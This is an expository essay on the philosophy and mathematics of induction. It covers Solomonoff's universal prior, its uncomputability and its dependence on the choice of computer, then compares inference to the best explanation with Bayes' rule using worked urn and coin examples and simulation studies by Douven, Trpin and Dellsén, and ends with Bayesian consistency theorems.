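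*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that Solomonoff's prior handles general laws better than the usual priors do. Suppose there are a million ravens and an ornithologist has seen a thousand, all black. A uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens gives "all ravens are black" a probability of only about 0.001. If we put half of the prior on a proportion of exactly 1, a hundred black ravens are enough to raise the probability to about 0.99. But a proportion of exactly 1/2 or 1/6 also seems to deserve some weight, and it is hard to say where to stop. Solomonoff's prior gives a positive weight to every proportion that a program can compute.

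### Guarantees for mixtures

The main results about Solomonoff's prior follow from a fact about all Bayesian mixtures. Take a list of hypotheses μ1, μ2 and so on, finite or infinite, with positive weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μi(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μi(x)

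This property is called dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μi(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gives probability p to the digit that comes next loses −log₂ p bits, so a forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit and a forecast of 1 loses none. The mixture therefore loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than hypothesis i, which is the bound already given for code lengths. If w(i) is 1/1024, the extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the string is.

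The same bound shows that the mixture converges on the truth if the truth is in the list. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024 predicts every digit with certainty and is always right. It loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence. Each time the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most ten times. For a probability of 0.99 or less, the limit is 689 times. A similar limit exists for every probability below 1, so the mixture's probability for the correct digit tends to 1.

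If the true hypothesis μ involves chance, the mixture's expected extra loss is the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between μ's probabilities for the next digit and the mixture's. These terms are never negative and add up to at most −log₂ w bits. The relative entropies therefore shrink to zero with probability 1, so the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

With the weights 2^(−K(μ)), the mixture's extra loss is at most K(μ) bits. Hutter also shows that the prior works for some hypotheses outside the list. If no program can compute a coin's bias, M still predicts almost as well as a uniform prior over all biases, because a short program can compute the uniform prior's predictions.

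### Putnam's diagonal argument

Given these guarantees, a mixture of every computable hypothesis would learn any pattern that a program can produce. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved, in a criticism of Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable method can learn all such patterns.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of 0s and 1s that it never learns. Each digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less at that step, and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule.

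For example, someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. If 1 stands for heads, Putnam's rule starts with a 1 because the probability of heads is 1/2. The probability of another 1 is now 2/3, so the next digit is 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, so the next digit is 1. The sequence continues as 101010 and so on, and this person never learns the pattern, even though it is one of the simplest there is.

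Adding the alternating pattern to the hypotheses would let the predictor learn it, but the enlarged predictor would still be unable to learn some other sequence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) notes that adding many such hypotheses greatly increases the computing time and still leaves some computable sequence on which the predictor's extra loss is infinite.

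A mixture over all computable hypotheses therefore cannot be computable. We could still value it as a standard if we assume that every process in nature is computable, but Sterkenburg considers this assumption hard to evaluate. We could instead assume nothing about nature and compare the mixture only with methods people can run. The mixture does nearly as well as each of them on any data. This guarantee resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to show that induction works if any method does, but it applies to a mixture that nobody can run.

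### Semi-measures

The mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970 by enlarging the class of hypotheses. No program can determine in general whether another program will keep printing digits forever, so no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Levin's class therefore also includes programs that stop printing. Suppose a string has a probability of 0.5, the same string followed by a 0 has 0.3, and the string followed by a 1 has 0.1. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that print the string and then stop. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semi-measure, because the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

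The semi-measures in Levin's class are semi-computable, which means a program can approximate their values from below. To approximate M(x), we run all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and add 2^(−L) whenever a program of L bits has printed x. The estimate never falls and converges on M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is. Putnam's rule no longer works directly, because we can use a rising estimate to confirm that a probability is above 1/2, but not that it is below. A program can also list the whole class, so a mixture over the class belongs to it. This mixture seems to be a universal predictor of the same kind as the predictors it dominates.

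We can approximate M from below, but a prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of its top and bottom rise. Sterkenburg proves that the predictions are not even semi-computable. If they were, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating. Each search must end, because otherwise the sequence would continue with 1s forever, and the predictor would learn this computable sequence. The whole sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor gives more than 1/2 to the wrong digit infinitely often, which contradicts the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence.

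The predictions are computable only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may rise and fall on the way, and no one can tell when they are close. Enlarging the class again to include all predictors of this kind does not help, because a version of Putnam's argument applies to them too. Using a computable rule to decide when to stop approximating does not help either, because the resulting predictor is computable, and there are computable sequences it can't learn.

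Sterkenburg argues that if a prediction method must both learn everything and be computable, we should conclude that no universal method exists. This is his reply to the possible defence that Solomonoff's predictor is the best available compromise between the two requirements. If we give up computability, an ordinary mixture over the computable hypotheses is simpler than Solomonoff's predictor and has no missing probability.

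### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If U and V are universal computers, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is because U can run any program for V after reading a translation program of c bits. If we fix both computers in advance, c divided by a string's length tends to zero as the string gets longer, so the string's complexity per digit becomes nearly the same on both.

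The theorem does not limit how much the choice of computer matters for a particular string. Suppose the programs for 010101 above were written for U, and another computer, V, starts by reading the first digit of its input. If that digit is 0, V prints 010101 and then 1s forever. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the input as U would. V is universal, and the complexity of any string is at most 1 bit greater on V than on U. But the program that continues with 1s now has a weight of 1/2 and the alternating program only 1/512, so the probability that the next digit is 0 falls from 0.94 to about 0.004.

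Hutter lists this dependence among the remaining problems, along with the prediction of short strings. He replies that we should never predict from a short string alone. If we put all our scientific knowledge in front of the new data, the total string is long, and any reasonable computer should give similar predictions. This solves the problem with V, since a single 0 after 010101 eliminates the program to which V gives the most weight. But Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over strings of a given length, however long. Hutter's reply therefore depends on the computer being reasonable, and calling V unreasonable already requires a judgement about which programs ought to be short.

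Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible from a person's "information vantage point", which includes all the data and software the person already has. For example, suppose we want to learn a function on the numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19, and we know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. We could have picked out the first function after one observation, but to pick out the second before seeing all three, we would have needed a program that already contained the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

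Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do much better than a person's own only if its code contains information about the data that the person lacked. This is a good reason not to worry about computers like V, which would have to be built with the answer in mind. The theorem still contains a constant that depends on the computer, so it guarantees little about short strings. The prior is also unique only relative to the information a person has, as it is for Jaynes, who allowed people with different information to start from different credences.

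### Simplicity and dominance

Sterkenburg argues that the success of Solomonoff's prior does not explain why we should follow Occam's razor, because the prior's preference for short programs is not what makes it succeed. The proofs that it learns every computable pattern use only dominance, which holds whenever every hypothesis has a positive weight. We could number the semi-measures in Levin's class in a computable way, starting with one that takes ten thousand pages to write down, and give number i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1, and the mixture also learns every computable sequence.

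The connection with length also depends on how we describe the prior. M is the probability of each string when a fair coin supplies the computer's input. If the coin is biased, programs of equal length no longer have equal weights. Yet Sterkenburg reports a theorem that, across all universal computers, a biased coin yields the same set of priors as a fair one. The set also contains every mixture of Levin's semi-measures with computable weights. We can therefore describe any prior in the set without mentioning length.

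Hutter gives a different reason for the weights 2^(−K). For any other computable prior w, there is a constant c such that K(μ) is at most −log₂ w(μ) + c for every hypothesis μ. Replacing w with the universal weights therefore raises the bound on the extra loss by at most c bits, and for some hypotheses it lowers the bound a great deal. This makes the universal weights a safe choice in the long run. But the universal weights defined by different computers match each other up to a constant, so the result cannot show that preferring short programs on one particular computer is right.

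Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must favour simplicity in a weak sense. Only finitely many hypotheses have descriptions shorter than a given length, so the total weight of the longer ones must shrink towards zero as the length grows. This follows from the probability axioms, but it gives no reason to prefer the simpler of any two particular hypotheses.

The preference for short programs can also have odd effects. Hutter shows that after n 1s in a row, the probability M assigns to a 0 coming next is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)). Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this probability is higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number. Hutter thinks this is not entirely absurd, since people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), an advocate's survey of such difficulties, concludes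 that the arguments are probably not yet enough to convince scientists that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction.

### Approximating the ideal

Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for induction, which real methods could approximate by limiting the length and running time of programs. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, go further by replacing the programs with six written hypotheses about a grid puzzle, scored by brevity and accuracy. They acknowledge that this gives up universality, since no scoring rule can help if the right hypothesis is not among the six.

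Some researchers think that language models, which predict the next word of a text, already approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a family of programs built from a trained model and a compressed text has a total weight no greater than M. Better training shortens the compressed text and so raises this lower bound, but they do not prove how close it comes to M. Their result about prediction divides one lower bound by another, which does not limit the error in the ratio. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose expected loss, averaged over the prior, is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. The extra squared error is at most proportional to η on average, but for infinitely many hypotheses μ it can be as large as a multiple of η × 2^(K(μ)). A predictor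 with a small average gap can therefore still predict very poorly when the truth is complex. The theorem does not show that any language model has a small gap, and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states that there is no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff's predictor and the transformer, the usual design for language models.

Sterkenburg doubts that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor gives much guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and time limit. The advice therefore rules out no computable method until someone specifies a computer, and any reason for choosing one computer over another is a reason for choosing a particular prior. The philosopher Sven Neth identified a related dilemma in 2023. Advocates answer the objection that the predictor is uncomputable by pointing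 to approximations, and the objection about the choice of computer by pointing out that all the ideal predictors converge on the truth. But computable approximations do not always converge, even with each other, so the two answers cannot both apply to the same predictor.

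## Explanatory power and content as rivals to Bayes' rule

Solomonoff's prior is a proposal about which hypotheses deserve a high probability, whereas Karl Popper thought that science should not aim at high probability. A theory can never be more probable than a claim it implies, so someone who wanted only probable beliefs could settle for trivial ones such as "it will rain or it won't". Popper concluded that scientists who seek theories with high content are seeking improbable ones.

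Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, and every number of violet balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The probability that all the balls are violet is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the probability that at least one is violet is 0.91. Someone draws five balls, putting each back before the next draw, and all five are violet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that all the balls are violet rises to 0.45, and the probability that at least one is violet rises to 1.

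The bold claim is still less probable than the cautious one, as it must be. But the draws have multiplied its probability by five, while the cautious claim's probability has risen by only a tenth. Rudolf Carnap came to distinguish how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis from how much the evidence raises its probability, since people use the word "confirmation" for both. A theory with high content must start with a low probability, but evidence can raise that probability a lot.

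Popper also proposed a measure of explanatory power. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, gives it as

[P(E | H) − P(E)] / [P(E | H) + P(E)]

For the five violet draws, the measure of explanatory power is 0.67 for "all the balls are violet" and 0.05 for "at least one ball is violet". Every term in the measure is a probability, so people can value explanatory power in this sense and still change their credences by conditioning.

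### Weighing content against error

Popper's point is a stronger objection to the idea that we should accept whatever is most probable. In the 1960s the philosopher Isaac Levi treated accepting a conclusion as a gamble, in which a true conclusion is worth more if it is more informative, and a false one is a loss.

Dellsén and Trpin use a scoring system of this kind in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*. A true conclusion earns a reward proportional to the share of false hypotheses it rules out, and a false conclusion receives a fixed penalty. In the ten-ball urn, "at least seven are violet" rules out seven of the ten false hypotheses if it is true, so it earns 0.7 if the largest possible reward is 1 point. After five violet draws its probability is 0.94, so with a penalty of 1 its expected score is about 0.61. The table shows which conclusion has the highest expected score for each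 of three penalties.

| Penalty for a false conclusion | Best conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least eight are violet | 0.87 |
| 1 | At least seven are violet | 0.94 |
| 10 | At least five are violet | 0.99 |

None of these is the most probable conclusion. "There are between 0 and 10 violet balls" has a probability of 1, but it scores zero. The credences in the calculation still come from Bayes' rule. How much a person values content can therefore affect which conclusions they accept without affecting how confident they are in them.

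### Believing the best explanation

In its traditional form, inference to the best explanation is a rule about what to believe, not about credences. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named the rule in 1965. *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021) quotes his suggestion that we judge explanations by whether they are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc than others, and whether they explain more.

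The rule can lead to a belief that is more likely false than true. If a good explanation is one that makes the evidence probable, then "all the balls are violet" is the best explanation of the five violet draws, but its probability is only 0.45. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* reports Finnur Dellsén's remedy for cases where the best explanations are almost equally good, which is to believe only what several of them have in common.

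Dellsén and Trpin apply a similar idea to uncertain evidence. Suppose you hear a thud and find your bins knocked over, which a raccoon would explain best. You may also have heard a car door slam, in which case a person would be a better explanation. Under a basic rule, you count the car door as evidence and conclude that a person knocked over the bins. Under a filtered rule, you leave out the car door and conclude that a raccoon did. Under a robust rule, you accept only conclusions that follow whether or not you heard the car door, such as that the wind wasn't responsible.

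To compare these rules, Dellsén and Trpin simulated agents who inferred a coin's bias from tosses they sometimes misperceived. An agent who was 70 per cent sure of a result was right about it 70 per cent of the time. They tested 780 combinations of settings, with 1,000 rounds for each possible bias. With ten tosses, seven possible biases, and equal rewards and penalties, the robust rule did best. With only three possible biases, the bolder rules often beat it. The robust rule also did much better than the others in a hard task where agents lost ten points for a mistake and gained none for a true conclusion. That result is less impressive, because under that scoring an agent who ruled nothing out would have had a perfect score.

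Dellsén and Trpin conclude that there may be no universally correct rule of this kind. They suggest testing a Bayesian who accepts the conclusion with the highest expected score, as in the table, but they did not do so. If such a Bayesian's prior and estimates of reliability matched the simulation, no rule using the same evidence could have a higher average score. Their comparison is still useful for people who can't work with exact credences.

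### Putting explanation into priors and likelihoods

Another version of the rule, for credences, says that people should be more confident in better explanations of their total evidence than in worse ones. A Bayesian can often agree. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, recalls an evening at a friend's house when the two of them saw a shadow pass the kitchen on its way to an empty bathroom and come back, and then a second shadow leave the bathroom. The friend concluded that they had seen a ghost. Pettigrew thought that they had failed to notice the friend's mother going in. They may have had different priors for ghosts, or disagreed about how likely a ghost would be to appear in that way.

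In some cases, only the priors can favour one hypothesis over another. The hypothesis that the world is as it appears and the hypothesis that a powerful deceiver makes it appear so can imply exactly the same experiences, so the likelihoods cannot separate them. In the three-ball urn, the likelihoods have to distinguish the hypotheses, because a violet draw favours one and a green draw favours the other. Objective Bayesians can go further and require priors that always make the better explanation more probable. *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* argues that the two approaches may be compatible without this requirement, because they capture much the same considerations.

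William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatory power is irrelevant to evidence. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* describes their example. Suppose we know how often heavy smokers get lung cancer, and that Smith is a heavy smoker. The probability that Smith has cancer might then be 0.6. If we then learned that smoking causes cancer, we could explain the frequencies, but the probability would still be 0.6. The example shows that, once we know the frequencies, Smith's illness is no further evidence that smoking causes cancer. But the frequencies may still be evidence that it does, since we would expect more cancer among smokers if smoking caused it.

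*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* proposes that a good explanation can justify belief without raising credence. In a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak, your phone is missing and either Jake or Barbara stole it. If your only evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but believing he did seems wrong. Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, and your credence reaches 0.91 because you learn that someone had sent you pictures proving Jake's involvement in a crime. Belief then seems justified, because Jake's motive helps you understand the theft. If this is right, explanation matters in the step from credence to belief, and Bayes' rule can still govern the credences.

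### A bonus for the best explanation

Igor Douven defends a rule that does conflict with conditioning. Bas van Fraassen had sketched it in 1989 in order to criticize it. We multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, and then add a bonus, c, to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If several are equally good, they share the bonus. Finally we divide by the total so that the credences sum to 1:

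new credence in H = [P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus for H] / total over all hypotheses

After a violet ball is drawn from the three-ball urn, the credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis with c = 0.1 is (1/3 + 0.1) / (1/2 + 0.1), or about 0.72. Bayes' rule, where c = 0, gives 0.67. The person who broke Bayes' rule in earlier sections had a credence of 9/10, which would require c = 7/6. *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) treats both rules as members of a larger family.

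Douven also considers milder rules, in which the bonus is proportional to both the credence Bayes' rule would give and a measure of explanatory power. With c = 0.1, Popper's measure gives a credence of 0.674 in the urn example. A measure from the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E), gives 0.682.

Pettigrew points out that conditioning gives the same result whether we apply it to the new evidence alone or to all the evidence, but that the bonus rule does not. Suppose the person draws a violet ball, puts it back, and then draws a green one. The two hypotheses now explain the whole sequence equally well, so they share the second bonus. Updating after each draw with c = 0.1 leaves the credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis at 0.55. If the green ball had come first, it would be 0.45. Updating once on both draws gives 0.50. The bonus rule therefore violates Jaynes's requirement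 that every way of working out a conclusion give the same result.

A person could avoid this by always updating the original prior on all the evidence at once. But the probability of any particular long sequence is tiny, so a fixed bonus would then outweigh everything else in the calculation. After six violet balls in ten draws, the credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis would be 0.999, compared with 0.80 under Bayes' rule. In Douven's simulations, agents update after every toss but judge the best explanation by the whole sequence so far.

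The bonus can also raise a credence whatever the new evidence turns out to be. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, all equally likely at first, and the coin lands heads 18 times in 30. Conditioning gives a credence of about 0.46 that the value is 0.6. However the next toss lands, 0.6 will still be the value closest to the observed frequency, so it will get the bonus. If the bonus is 0.1, the credence rises to 0.54 after heads and 0.56 after tails. By the reasoning Friedman used against maximum entropy, the credence was therefore too low before the toss.

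### A different prior with the same posteriors

Van Fraassen used David Lewis's sure-loss argument against the bonus rule. Douven replies that a foreseeable loss can be worth accepting. A restaurant meal costs money but may be worth the price, and the same may be true of a non-Bayesian rule.

Douven also has a device for avoiding the loss altogether. We choose a probability for each possible piece of evidence and multiply it by the credences that the bonus rule recommends after that evidence. The products form a new prior. For the urn, with c = 0.1 and equal probabilities for violet and green, the new prior is:

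| | Violet draw | Green draw |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly violet | 0.361 | 0.139 |
| Mostly green | 0.139 | 0.361 |

A person with this prior who conditions on a violet draw will have a credence of 0.361 / 0.5, or 0.72, in the mostly-violet hypothesis. The bonus rule gives the same value. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against this person.

This person's likelihood for a violet draw is 0.72 if the urn is mostly violet, even though they know that two of the three balls would then be violet and that the draw is random. This violates what Lewis called the Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known chances. Pettigrew proves that no choice of probabilities for violet and green avoids this violation when c is greater than zero. The person would pay 72 cents for a bet that returns $1 on a violet draw and is cancelled if the urn is mostly green. If the bet goes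 ahead, the known chances make it worth only 67 cents.

Douven says that people can see such a loss coming and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers that by their own credences the last bet is still worth taking, even counting the bets they have already made. Anyone who switches from the original prior to the new one without any evidence is also open to a sure loss.

The device can match the bonus rule's credences at one chosen moment, but not always at every step of a long series. In the coin example, a Bayesian's current credence that the value is 0.6 must be an average of the credences they might have after the next toss. No prior can therefore yield 0.46 now and either 0.54 or 0.56 next, because both are higher than 0.46.

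### Speed and accuracy

The case for accepting these drawbacks rests mainly on simulations. In his 2020 paper, Douven reran a 2013 study that used a coin with the same eleven possible values. For each value, he simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. Two agents with uniform priors updated after every toss, one using Bayes' rule and the other using a bonus of 0.05. Douven recorded when each agent's credence in the true value first exceeded 0.9.

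Except for coins that always land the same way, the bonus rule most often reached this point around the 100th toss, whatever the coin's bias. Bayes' rule mostly took much longer. The same was true when Douven required the credence to stay above 0.9 for the rest of the sequence. For most biases, the bonus rule had a slightly higher average squared error, but the differences were not statistically significant.

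Pettigrew doubts that speed in this sense is worth much. A rule could ignore all evidence from the ten-ball urn until the tenth draw, then become certain that the urn contains as many violet balls as the sample did. If this rule ever finds the truth, it does so at the tenth draw, so by Douven's measure it is faster than either of the others. But if half the balls are violet, it becomes certain of the wrong number about three times in four and never corrects it.

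In a later study with sequences of 1,000 draws, Douven found that the bonus rule was usually more accurate than Bayes' rule at each of five checkpoints. But when Bayes' rule did better, the margin was much larger. Pettigrew compares preferring the bonus rule to favouring a drug because it usually helps, when it is equally likely to help a little, help very slightly, or do terrible harm.

The theorem that conditioning has the lowest expected error is about the average error over all possible biases of the coin, weighted by the prior. Another rule can therefore do better for one chosen bias without contradicting the theorem. For example, a person who insists that every coin is fair will be more accurate than any Bayesian whenever the coin is fair.

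### Decisions with a fixed threshold

Pettigrew cites a practical counterpart to expected accuracy, a theorem that Brown proved in 1976, extending one by Good. If a person will learn something and then make a choice, conditioning leads to choices at least as good, in expectation under their prior, as any other updating rule would. Suppose the person at the three-ball urn can pay 70 cents, after a violet draw, for a bet that returns $1 if the urn is mostly violet. With a bonus of 0.1 their credence is 0.72, so they buy. But the bet is worth only 67 cents given a violet draw, calculated from the credences they had before it. Pettigrew extends the theorem to a series of decisions, provided that the person can tell from the evidence at each stage which decision they face.

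Douven's intensive-care simulation seems to support the opposite conclusion. It started with 200 simulated doctors. Fifty used Bayes' rule, and 50 used each of three rules with a bonus, namely the fixed bonus and the milder rules based on Popper's and Good's measures. Each doctor treated 100 patients. Test results arrived one at a time, and the doctor had to use them to work out which of eleven hypotheses described the patient's condition while the patient's risk of death kept rising. The right intervention lowered the risk and the wrong one raised it. Doctors intervened as soon as their credence in some hypothesis exceeded 0.9. The half of the doctors whose patients had the best survival rates went on to the next generation, along with a copy of each.

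Douven ran this for 100 generations and repeated the process 100 times. The Bayesians died out every time. Doctors with the fixed bonus were the most common at the end, typically with a bonus of about 0.01, and 87.3 per cent of their patients survived.

Douven chose a fixed threshold because studies of physicians suggest that they use one. But 0.9 may be too high for this task. In one of Douven's illustrations, the right intervention halves the risk of death and the wrong one moves it halfway to 1, so a patient whose risk is 0.5 ends up at 0.25 or 0.75. A doctor who had to choose between intervening now and never intervening should therefore act once their credence that the intervention is right exceeds 0.5. Further tests may justify some delay, but waiting for 0.9 may lead to more deaths. A small bonus gets the doctor past 0.9 sooner, so it may help mainly by compensating for the high threshold.

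Pettigrew makes the same objection to Douven's game, in which players must raise a hand when their credence passes 0.9. A Bayesian would choose when to raise a hand by comparing expected scores. Douven's hospital had no Bayesian doctors who could choose when to act.

### Sharing opinions

Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, studied groups of agents who learn from one another as well as from their own evidence. In each round, the agents updated on tosses of coins that all had the same bias, then averaged their credences with those of agents whose opinions were close enough to their own. Douven and Wenmackers tried bonuses from 0 to 1 and various definitions of "close enough". For every bias except 0.1 and 0.9, some combination with a bonus above 0 had a lower average error than Bayes' rule did under any definition. They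 concluded that inference to the best explanation does better in a social setting by every desirable criterion.

Pettigrew objects that the supposed Bayesians in this study are Bayesian only about their own tosses. Averaging is a poor way to learn from other people's opinions. Suppose two people have identical three-ball urns, and each draws a violet ball and so has a credence of 2/3 that the urns are mostly violet. Averaging leaves them both at 2/3. But together they have seen two violet draws, which support a credence of 4/5. Since both started at even odds, they could have reached this by multiplying their odds of 2 to 1. A bonus that exaggerates the evidence may partly make up for what averaging loses.

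Pettigrew suggests using the geometric mean instead, citing a theorem by Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart. For people with the same prior, the geometric mean gives the same result as conditioning on everyone's evidence. But they must share their credences about what each of them drew, not just about the urns, because the geometric mean of 2/3 and 2/3 is still 2/3.

### Coins in dim light

*Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (Trpin and Pellert 2019) reports the most striking results in favour of a bonus. Its simulated agents watch coin tosses in poor light and are never certain how the coin landed. One agent uses Jeffrey's rule, the standard Bayesian method for uncertain evidence, and the other adds a bonus of 0.1. Trpin and Pellert ran 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses each, divided equally among eleven biases and five kinds of lighting. The table shows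 how often each agent's credence first passed 0.95 for the true bias and how often for a false one, along with the average squared error over time.

| | Jeffrey's rule | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Passed 0.95 for the true bias | 16% | 49% |
| Passed 0.95 for a false bias | 24% | 30% |
| Never passed 0.95 | 60% | 20% |
| Error after 100 tosses | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Error after 1,000 tosses | 1.06 | 0.02 |

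The agent using Jeffrey's rule became less accurate as the evidence accumulated. Trpin and Pellert explain why with the example of a coin that always lands heads, tossed in lighting that leaves the agents only 80 per cent sure of each result. After about 15 tosses, the agent already expects heads with a probability of about 0.8, so becoming 80 per cent sure that the next toss was heads doesn't change its credences. Its credence in the true bias stays at about 0.3.

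This is a serious failure, but it depends on how the simulation represents the evidence. An agent who already expects heads and then glimpses heads should end up more than 80 per cent sure of heads. A Bayesian can allow for this by conditioning on the toss having looked like heads. If glimpses are right 80 per cent of the time, that appearance has a likelihood of 0.8 for a coin that always lands heads and 0.5 for a fair coin. Each glimpse of heads then multiplies the odds in favour of the always-heads coin by 1.6, so the agent keeps learning.

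The agents' glimpses were also more reliable than the agents realized, since the side they thought more likely had always come up, even when they were only 60 per cent sure. The agent with the bonus chose the best explanation by counting these more likely sides, which in effect treated the glimpses as reliable. Dellsén and Trpin's later simulations corrected the agents' underconfidence by making them misperceive tosses as often as their uncertainty implied. Since all the biases were equally common in the 2019 study, the expected-accuracy theorem implies that a Bayesian who knew how reliable the glimpses were could not have had a higher expected error than the agent with the bonus.

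Trpin and Pellert also tried a set of 100 coins, of which 50 were fair and 42 nearly fair, and told the agents so. After 100 tosses, Jeffrey's rule had the lower error, 0.48 compared with 0.54. By 250 tosses, the bonus rule had the lower error, 0.20 compared with 0.39. But in 47 per cent of runs, the first bias that the agent with the bonus became at least 95 per cent confident of was false, compared with 3 per cent for the other agent. Someone who could watch only a few dozen tosses would have good reason to avoid the bonus.

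### Theorems and simulations

Douven argues that a single situation in which another rule does better is enough to refute the claim that everyone should always use Bayes' rule. The theorems show that no other rule does better, on average, for people whose priors and likelihoods match how cases arise and who are free to choose the best action. This holds for every problem of that kind, whereas a simulation covers only the settings its designer chose.

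But real people use fixed thresholds, average their opinions with their friends', and misjudge their own eyesight. Simulations can measure what the theorems do not show, which is how much worse Bayes' rule performs under these conditions and whether a simple correction would help. Douven's hospital simulation gives some reason to think that a doctor who can't change a threshold of 0.9 would save more patients by adding a small bonus to the probability of the best explanation.

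Douven thinks the bonus rule has an advantage because people can adjust c to suit their circumstances, while Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust. In the hospital simulation, however, the best value of c emerged from many generations of selection by patient survival. Bayesian doctors could have used the same records to choose a better threshold, but the simulation did not include that option.

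## Whether Bayesian learning reaches the truth, and what happens when the model is wrong

The theorems in favour of Bayes' rule concern averages over the reasoner's own prior, so they guarantee little to someone whose prior is badly wrong. As Bayesians often reply, the prior hardly matters in the long run when enough evidence will lead any open-minded person to the truth. This condition holds for coins and dice but not in general, and it requires the truth to be among the hypotheses.

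### Doob's theorem

The mathematician Joseph Doob published the basic result in 1949. Suppose a hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior and then generates a series of independent observations. As Miller explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018), the posterior will then concentrate more and more tightly around that hypothesis, with probability 1. The main condition is that no two hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities.

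The proof relies on the law of total probability, which implies that a person's credence always equals the average of its possible next values. Such a credence cannot keep fluctuating for ever, so it settles on the credence the person would have after seeing infinitely many observations. The frequencies in those observations would reveal the true hypothesis.

However, the "probability 1" in the theorem is probability according to the prior. Someone certain that a coin lands heads one time in three satisfies the theorem, but will never learn the coin's true bias if it is different. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior can guarantee success for a very large set of hypotheses. If a model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the hypotheses for which learning fails have zero total volume. But Miller accepts that we cannot use the theorem to determine whether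 a particular hypothesis is one of them. The guarantee for Solomonoff's mixtures is stronger, since it covers every hypothesis with a positive weight, but no prior can give positive weight to every hypothesis in a continuous range.

### Priors that rule nothing out

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) examines Bayesian learning when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For a coin or a six-sided die, the posterior converges on the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. This condition is not enough for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman had constructed a prior that meets it but leads to certainty about the wrong distribution. Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior, so the 1986 paper examines one that a Bayesian had suggested for practical use.

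Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity θ from measurements with errors, and knows only that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. They put a bell-shaped prior on θ and a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over whole distributions, on the distribution of the errors. The Dirichlet prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails.

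For some error distributions with three peaks, the resulting estimate does not converge to the true value. If θ is 0, the estimate from a large sample is about equally likely to be close to some number γ or to −γ. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to 0.

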